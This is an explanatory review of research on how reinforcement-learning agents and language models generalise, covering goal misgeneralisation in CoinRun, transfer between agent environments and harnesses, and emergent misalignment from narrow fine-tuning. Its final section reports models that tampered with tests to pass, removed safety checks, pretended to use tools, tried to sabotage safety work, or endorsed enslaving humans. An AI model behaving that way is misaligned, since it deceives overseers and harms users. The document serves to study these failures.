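Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, explain why agents trained on a limited number of levels can do poorly on new levels, even when these come from the same source. Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so following the map earns more reward there and the robot learns to rely on it. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it will do worse in new zoos than a robot that looks through the windows.

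The map shows everything the robot needs to know, but the robot can't be sure what a new map means. Several ways of reading maps fit all the training zoos, and each corresponds to a different possible world. Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy's expected score on new levels is its average score across these worlds, weighted by how probable each one is:

expected score of π = Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π)

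D is the evidence from training, P(M | D) is the probability of world M given that evidence, and J_M(π) is the score of policy π in world M. The policy with the best average score across worlds need not be the best in any single world. For example, a robot that is unsure of the map should look through the windows, even though a robot that could read the map would never do so.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. An agent had to keep guessing what an item was until it got the answer right, and it lost a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm produced an agent that repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. Suppose a new picture has a 70% chance of being a shirt, a 20% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress. An agent that always answers "shirt" will never be right in 30% of cases, so it loses an average of 30 points if it has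 100 guesses. An agent that rules out each wrong answer loses an average of only 0.4 points. Even an agent with no memory can limit its average loss to about 1.6 points by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

General steering requires an agent to recover from mistakes, and trying something else is a simple way to do so. An agent that has mastered all its training levels rarely gets stuck in them, so training seldom rewards it for recovering. Adding more levels helps the agent interpret new ones correctly, and probably also keeps it making mistakes for longer, so that recovering continues to earn reward. This may partly explain why Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found that adding random actions during CoinRun training improved generalisation more than standard methods of preventing overfitting did. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness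 can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

The training method affects how many levels an agent needs. When a standard algorithm trained an agent on only 50 mazes from Procgen, the agent's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained network's. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this decline by training four policies on different random samples of the mazes and penalising each for departing from a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, their method also improved scores on new levels in three of the four Procgen games they tested.

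### A coin that is always on the right

In the original CoinRun experiments, the coin was at the far right in both the training and test levels. A score of 98% on new levels showed that an agent could get past unfamiliar obstacles, but not whether it was heading for the coin or just the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether agents learn to get the coin or to reach the end of the level. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, many more levels than an agent needs to play well, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

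The success rate alone can hide this failure. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels. But a simple policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and other hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

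*Goal Misgeneralization* reports the same failure in agents with about 100 million training levels available, a thousand times as many. A rough calculation shows why the extra levels don't help. Suppose the coin is away from the end in a share s of the training levels, and an agent that ignores it misses it in a share m of those. Compared with an agent that always collects the coin, it loses

s × m

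of the available reward. If the coin is always at the end, s is zero and the two agents earn the same reward, whether there are 100 levels or 100 million. The reward gives no reason to prefer one goal to the other, so the outcome depends on which the network learns more easily.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger percentages reduced them further. If m is about 0.4, roughly how often Armstrong and colleagues' agent failed to collect the coin, then with 2% of levels randomized, an agent that ignores the coin loses less than 1% of the available reward. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, so moving the coin in a few thousand levels did more to correct the goal than adding almost 100 million levels with the coin at the end.

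In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also went to coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one. The training levels only had to make "go to the coin" a better rule than "go to the end", not cover every place where the coin might later appear.

Weak separation doesn't always work, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, the agents still relied on location. The agents stopped doing so only when the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway, so it loses little reward by using the wrong rule.

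Varied layouts therefore teach an agent to deal with new obstacles, but it learns where to go from varied coin positions. Adding layouts without moving the coin can produce an agent that skilfully reaches the wrong place, when it would otherwise have got lost. Langosco and colleagues list sufficiently varied training as a condition for goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that has only memorised a few levels will fail in new ones without competently pursuing any goal.

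### Knowing what to vary

Designers can separate the intended goal from the features that accompany it only if they know what those features are. Even in CoinRun, "the end of the level" could mean the far right or the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

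In another maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, which it could recognise by its colour or its shape. The designers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it picked the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. To teach the agent to look for lines, the designers would have had to include lines of other colours in training, or yellow objects that earned no reward.

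An agent can learn to pursue a misleading feature even if that feature doesn't match the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests, each of which required a key. Only opening chests earned reward, but there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one after training, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half of them were useless.

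Sometimes agents need longer training episodes, rather than more varied objects, to learn the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which agents collect apples for reward and pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Longer training episodes fixed the problem because they included periods without monsters, though a designer might not think of episode length as a kind of variety.

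The same paper gives an unplanned example. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its penalties. The agent's creators suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

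According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, a core difficulty is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they deploy a system. They can randomise many features without knowing which ones matter, but only features that the simulator lets them change.

Another approach is to look for several goals that fit the training data and choose between them later. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent observe 50 unrewarded levels with randomly placed coins. Their algorithm produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the end of the level. After a person picked the right goal and the agent trained on it, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing, collected it in 65.4%. The method reduces the need to anticipate misleading features, but it still needs new levels in which the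 candidate goals require different behavior. The evidence is limited to one game, and the algorithm is proprietary to a company that employs some of the researchers.

### Many tasks in one world

CoinRun varies the level but always has the same goal. DeepMind's XLand generates both three-dimensional worlds and the games played in them, and includes each player's goal in its input. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that an agent trained on 700,000 games earned at least some reward in every held-out level that humans could solve. This is strong evidence of broad competence, but only within one simulator, where the controls and physics stay much the same from game to game.

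More recently, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such competence extends when the agent's body and the task's mechanics also change. It generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks, in which the agent might control a car, a pinball machine or a walking robot. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. Agents solved most of the small hand-designed test levels and fewer of the medium-sized ones. On the largest, they improved slowly and unevenly.

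Many randomly generated levels were trivial or impossible, and impossible ones probably became more common as the levels grew. Matthews and colleagues therefore selected training levels with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate. This value peaks at 0.25 when the agent solves a level half the time and is zero when it always or never solves it. Stooke and colleagues also had to keep adjusting XLand's tasks to the agent's progress, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. A generator can therefore produce much more variety than an agent can learn from.

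Kinetix also provides direct evidence of transfer. In one level, a car has to drive away from its target to build up enough speed to jump a gap. An agent that trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. An agent with general training solved it about 5% of the time at first, which gave it enough successes to learn from, and became reliable after a little more training. We would expect this if varied training taught something about motion that isn't specific to one task. But Matthews and colleagues saw general training turn failure into success in only 2 of their 74 hand-designed levels. More often, it sped up later learning, and in one of the four levels they examined closely, it slowed learning down.

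Results with fewer tasks are less encouraging. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or opening a drawer, partly because a common earlier benchmark had treated different running speeds as different tasks. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard meta-learning method on sets of 10 to 45 tasks, and its success on held-out tasks was about the same for every size. Forty-five tasks may be too few, since the regression networks needed thousands, or the method may be too weak to benefit from the extra tasks. The rewards also guide the arm through each stage of a task, such as reaching for an object and then gripping it, so this is not a pure test of outcome-based training.

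*Meta-World+* also casts doubt on earlier comparisons between methods. The benchmark's reward functions had changed without clear documentation, and researchers had compared scores from different versions. Switching from the old rewards to the new ones alone raised one method's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 71.4% to 84.9%.

When McLean and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on more tasks, its average success on those tasks fell, probably because it ran out of capacity. Their other study, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), also varied the size of the network. A simple network performed at least as well as more elaborate designs with the same number of parameters, so much of the apparent benefit of those designs came from their size. Large networks also showed signs of losing their ability to keep learning when they trained on few tasks,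 but not when they trained on more. Experiments that add tasks without enlarging the network may therefore underestimate the value of variety. However, this study tested the networks only on their training tasks, so it doesn't show whether larger networks with more tasks would also do better on new ones.

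## Do language-model agents transfer to environments they were not trained in?

In most experiments, outcome-based training improves language-model agents' performance in new environments, but by far less than in the training environment. As with instruction tuning, some of the apparent transfer may come from pretraining. Game-playing agents usually train in one simulator with one set of controls. A language model reads and writes text, so developers can train the same model to solve puzzles, shop on a website and edit files, and then test it on something else. Researchers can therefore measure how varied training is by counting whole environments instead of levels within one game.

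### Counting environments

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand. Each has one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, finding an integral and completing a Sudoku grid, and the model has to work out its answer in text without running any code. The team set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger set included all the smaller ones, and the set of 1 contained only multiplication.

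Each larger set of training environments led to higher accuracy on the 50 held-out environments for all four models, which had between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The multiplication program can generate unlimited problems, so the larger sets didn't help just by supplying more problems. This is good evidence that training on more varied environments improves transfer. It is weaker evidence of how much each addition helps, because the team tried only one set of each size, and a different set of four might have done better or worse.

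Some held-out environments also closely resemble training ones. For example, the test set includes CountdownClose and SubgraphIsomorphism, and the largest training set includes CountdownEqual and GraphIsomorphism. In each of the 400 environments, the model gets one question and gives one answer, so it never has to deal with an obstacle partway through.

Zeng and colleagues then used all 400 environments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. Its developers had already spent more than 20,000 hours of processor time training it on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 hours of training on the environments raised its average score on six public tests of maths, programming and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised the score by only 0.49 points.

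Variety may account for only part of this difference. The model had little left to learn from the original problems, so other new problems might also have helped. The 400 environments also get harder as the model improves, with a more difficult level added when it answers 90% of the hardest current problems correctly. In a separate experiment with 256 environments, models trained on a fixed range of difficulty did consistently worse. Zeng and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, using a model that had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It scored about 2 points higher after training on the 400 environments than after training on 103,000 maths problems.

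The number of environments also depends on what counts as one. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* builds new environments by combining existing ones, for example by linking them in sequence. Training on combinations of 50 environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones. How varied training effectively is may therefore depend on both how many skills a model needs and how many ways it has to combine them.

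*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of problems fixed and varied only the number of environments. In one condition, a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems that all required writing a program to match a description and examples. In the other, it trained on 5,000 of these and 5,000 from each of three related environments: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test.

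The model trained on the mixture scored better on maths tests, although neither condition included maths problems. On programming tests, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten. The mixture had similar advantages over 25,000 real competition problems, but those problems also came from a different source. Using 81,000 real problems instead of 25,000 brought little improvement. All four environments involve short programs, so the variety is still fairly narrow. The mixture may have helped with maths because predicting a program's output also takes careful calculation.

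### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, studied agents that act over several steps and see the result of each action. They trained a model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a search engine for answering questions (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses the same design and gives the small number of public environments for agents as the reason. The table shows Xi and colleagues' average scores, out of 100, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

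| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the training environment and by 3.4 points in other environments. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

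The average gain in other environments was small, but results varied widely. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 combinations of training environment and new environment, and fell in the other 5. More than 60% of the total improvement was in BabyAI, where the model already scored 67 before training. Training in a different environment lowered the ALFWorld score by an average of 1.4 points.

Transfer within an environment was much stronger than transfer between environments. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the larger model improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the harder ones, but it did not get any better at household tasks.

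### Background knowledge and formats

Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer partly to how much background knowledge each environment requires. TextCraft and BabyAI require little, so agents can more easily apply skills from other environments to them. They also point to the format of observations and actions. ALFWorld, for example, responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which doesn't explain what went wrong.

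Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3 but raised the smaller model's from 15.3 to 28.4. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think that agents trained there come to depend on the list. This could explain the larger model's drop, but it can't be the whole explanation because the smaller model improved after the same training.

Their classification of the environments has a similar problem. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five of its properties, including the need for background knowledge and how strictly they check actions, yet training in other environments usually helped performance in TextCraft and hurt it in ALFWorld. The number of kinds of action may also matter, since ALFWorld has 13 and TextCraft has three. Five environments are too few to separate these explanations.

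The largest gain in a new environment came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the original model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and struggled to find the right product among the results. After SearchQA training, it searched for key details and picked out the relevant information. Both environments have a search action, so the model could reuse this skill without learning a new format. Searching well is useful in many places, but it is a much narrower skill than general steering.

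Learning to recover from failure seems to transfer less well. In another example, a model trained in SearchQA failed at first, then made its searches more specific until it found what it needed, while a model trained in ALFWorld kept repeating nearly the same search. Xi and colleagues also used a language model to classify the agents' errors. In WebShop, contradictions and forgotten steps made up 4.3% of errors by agents trained there and 21.9% of errors by agents trained elsewhere.

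### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in one environment and then in another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually kept most of what it had learned. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about the same as models trained in just one of the two. In one exception, a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model trained in BabyAI alone.

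Training in a second environment added little transfer to the other three. Across all 20 pairs, the average gain in environments the model had not trained in was about 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one. The order of training also made a large difference in some cases. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, but the reverse order gave 25.0, below the original model's score. Xi and colleagues suggest that starting in BabyAI helps because it gives more detailed feedback.

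Training on a mixture of all five environments worked about as well as training in them one after another. This shows that one model can become good at all five, but it may have learned a separate set of tricks for each. Because training used every environment, the experiment couldn't test transfer to a new one. The results don't contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, who added dozens of environments and tested the model on problems with a similar format.

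### Changing the software around the model

An agent can also fail when the software around it changes, even if the task stays the same. This software, called a harness, gives the model its instructions and tools, shows it the results of its actions, and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of five parts of a harness, which gives 243 combinations. In one version of the tools, for example, the names are meaningless and some tools are decoys.

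They trained models with 18 of these combinations, chosen so that every pair of versions from different parts appeared together exactly twice. They tested the models on 18 new combinations and on Claude Code, a commercial coding tool with its own harness. The table shows a 30-billion-parameter model's scores on a set of tasks involving files.

| Training | Original harness | New combinations | Claude Code |
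|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

A test in the original harness alone would have shown no difference between the two models. When the harness changed, the model trained with one harness lost nearly 12 points, while the other lost only one, so some of what the first model learned was specific to its training harness. However, most of the improvement in Claude Code did not require varied harnesses, because the score there was 37.6 before training.

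One of the single harnesses also prepared a model for Claude Code nearly as well as a varied set did. Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model with each of four harnesses separately. Its average Claude Code score on three sets of tasks ranged from 28.6 to 36.1, compared with 37.2 after training with 18 harnesses. The best single harness included decoy tools, shortened histories and required progress checks, so a demanding harness may provide much of the benefit of a varied set. The model trained with that harness fell further behind on the new combinations, scoring 35.8 compared with 40.9 after varied training.

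Training on more harnesses did not always help. With the same amount of training, the smaller model did worse after training on all 243 harnesses than on a balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the ones used in the test. It trained on about 270 tasks per harness with 18 harnesses, but only about 20 with 243. It also did worse after training on 18 harnesses chosen at random than on the balanced set.

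Another language model rated how the agents behaved. Training with 18 harnesses instead of one most improved how well they tracked progress, followed required procedures and recovered from errors. Tracking progress and recovering from errors are closer to general steering than knowing a tool's name is. But the agents showed these improvements on the kind of task they had trained on.

### Transfer between kinds of reasoning

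Changing the harness leaves the underlying task the same. Studies of reasoning instead test transfer between subjects, for example by training a model on logic and testing it on algebra.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) found large gains on kinds of tasks the models had not been trained on. Models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, and models trained on logic improved by 13.3% on pattern-recognition tasks. The paper suggests that the models learned from the games to satisfy several constraints at once. But they remained poor at the games, so they may have learned something simpler, such as how to lay out an answer.

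Other studies found that transfer can be weak or negative. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared existing models and found that those trained on maths, programming or both improved by an average of 11.08 points on maths and 5.82 on programming. Their average change on knowledge-heavy tasks was −0.27 points, although training on such tasks did help with maths and programming. The models may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at programming.

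Pretraining may explain part of this pattern. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at maths, programming and science after training in other domains. They improved at logic, simulation and reading tables mainly when trained directly on those tasks. Pretraining data contains less material of these kinds. Even in maths and programming, training in other domains helped much less on the harder tests.

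*When Domains Interact* (2026) found a particularly large difference in logic. Training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while models trained on maths or science levelled off at roughly 30%. The paper suggests that pretraining may have included too little logic. If so, reinforcement learning on almost any subject might bring out a model's existing maths skills, but it couldn't bring out logic skills that the model never acquired. Varying the pretraining data would test this more directly, but these studies didn't do so.

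### Formatting, existing skills and problem solving

A model can also gain points in a new environment by learning to format its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 13% to 65%. Much of this rise probably came from better formatting. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems where the original model already formatted its answers correctly, accuracy rose only from 83% to 88%, though this still removed nearly a third of the errors. Imitation training alone brought no improvement on GSM8K, so reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's reasoning as well.

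*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands, and the model's score on this task rose by 14.2 points. Without further training, it also improved at predicting the results of actions in software engineering (by 11.5 points) and web search (by 11.8 points). Since the formats differ, the paper concludes that the model learned more about how environments respond to actions, not just formatting. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very fast for learning something new, so the training may instead have brought out knowledge from pretraining. The experiment also tested only the model's predictions, not whether it could use them to choose better actions.

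The best evidence that familiar formats alone do not explain transfer comes from *CrossEnv* (2026), which trained agents on tasks that span several environments. The agents improved on new combinations of those environments. They also tended to improve on tasks that needed 16 to 28 tool calls, although no training task had needed more than 14. On outside benchmarks, they improved on average even on the tasks least similar to the training tasks, and they did not consistently improve more on more similar tasks. If they had learned only formats, they should have improved most on the most similar tasks.

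These experiments suggest that formatting and skills from pretraining account for much of the transfer, but that agents also learn some reusable habits, such as searching for key details and keeping track of progress. These habits are probably too limited to count as general steering, because most agents improved only slightly in environments that worked differently from their training environments. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models might transfer more because they start with more skills, but Xi and colleagues found almost no difference in average transfer between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

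## Can narrow training produce broad dispositions?

The agents in those experiments mostly failed to carry skills from one environment to another. Training can also change a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do among the things it can already do. Several experiments since 2025 have found that a narrow final stage of training can change these dispositions on subjects the training didn't cover. A system might therefore pursue an aim in many kinds of task even though its developers rewarded that aim in only one.

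### Imitating bad examples

In the best-known experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the dataset had 6,000 artificial programming tasks, and the model learned by imitation to write code with security flaws. Afterwards it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

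They also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The classroom control is especially informative because those models learned to write the same insecure code. The difference was whether the code implied that the assistant was helping a teacher or secretly giving users something dangerous.

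Dubiński and colleagues repeated the classroom control with a newer model, GPT-4.1, which gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the classroom requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. A legitimate reason for the request therefore greatly reduced the spread of misalignment but didn't always prevent it.

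The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, unlike the matching sets of correct answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested things such as robbing a bank.

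Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grader to score well without doing the task as intended. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this training still produced emergent misalignment, although the effect was weak or absent in two models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. This was also imitation, since the models copied hacks instead of discovering them.

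### Rewarding bad results

Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one field at a time. Many of these runs made the model misaligned on unrelated questions, but rewarding correct answers did not.

Real reward hacking gave a more mixed result. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. By the end of training, it did this about 80% of the time. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more likely than a model trained under a stricter grader to pretend it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

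Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in a setting closer to a developer's real training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, the models first read factual material about reward hacks and were then trained by reinforcement learning in environments they could exploit. At about the time they learned to do so, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Both studies suggest that cheating on programming tasks can lead to deception and sabotage, even when a model's answers to general questions are not hostile.

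MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. As in the classroom control, what the behaviour means in context seems to affect how far it spreads.

### Reinforcing good behaviour

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026 by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations designed to bring out 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 fields, and each had its own criteria for rewards. They also trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

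The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit from outside the dataset, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. But its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment was not statistically significant.

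Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the conversations from the broader version but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. This brought no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, so the earlier gains came from what the grader rewarded, not from the subject matter. Some of the improvement reflected greater caution. The model rewarded for beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But when they counted only questions both models answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

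These tests are not independent. A test for deception and a test for reward hacking may both partly measure honesty, so a single change in the model could improve its results on both. Jagadeesh and colleagues consider this overlap part of their hypothesis that a few general tendencies underlie many kinds of aligned behaviour. Also, only the added 5% of the training was narrow, and the rest was the usual mixture of tasks.

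### Shifting a persona

The main explanation for these results is that a language model already represents many personas, because it was trained on text by and about many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on insecure code could raise the probability of each flawed answer separately, or it could strengthen a malicious persona, which makes all the flawed answers more likely at once. That persona also has views about money, power and human beings, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

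Wang and colleagues looked for such personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. The most influential feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change.

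Other findings fit this account. A "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. About 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code, which would be surprising if the model had learned hundreds of separate bad habits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions corresponding to personas form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model.

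Alternatively, narrow training may simply erode a model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more (correlation of −0.60), which fits this idea, although such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

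*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that pretraining and the fine-tuning data both affect emergent misalignment. On two large sets of questions, the scores of between 60% and 85% of the misaligned models correlated significantly with those of the pretrained model. But the same model gave different patterns of answers after training on different narrow datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, which makes it hard to choose between the explanations.

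### How far the effect spreads

The 20% figure for GPT-4o came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds.

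Insecure code may be an unusually weak trigger, though. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which one 32-billion-parameter model gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The low rates for insecure code are evidence that emergent misalignment isn't inevitable, but they don't show that it is always rare.

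The format of the prompt also has a large effect. Dubiński and colleagues reported that after GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when questions resembled programming tasks. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. This model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of normal questions, but to 25% when asked to format its answers as Python code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training data while keeping the content the same reduced emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

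In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It had learned to misbehave on subjects other than cooking, but only when the prompt suggested fish or the sea. A disposition can therefore spread across subjects while depending on a cue from training, and a test without that cue won't detect it.

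Some training has little effect outside its own field. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code with real security flaws. After they excluded versions of the model that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Researchers need to exclude such versions because a damaged model can give harmful answers without having a harmful disposition.

An overall rate of misbehaviour also hides which kinds of misbehaviour spread. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. We would expect the models to behave more alike if every narrow dataset simply switched on one general "evil" persona.

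### Preferences without pretraining

Language models are pretrained on so much text that it is hard to tell how much of this spread depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied small agents with no pretraining. Each agent learned from reward to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a series of randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal object, and another 96 trained in two stages, usually with a different object in each. After training, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes that the agents had never seen.

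Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

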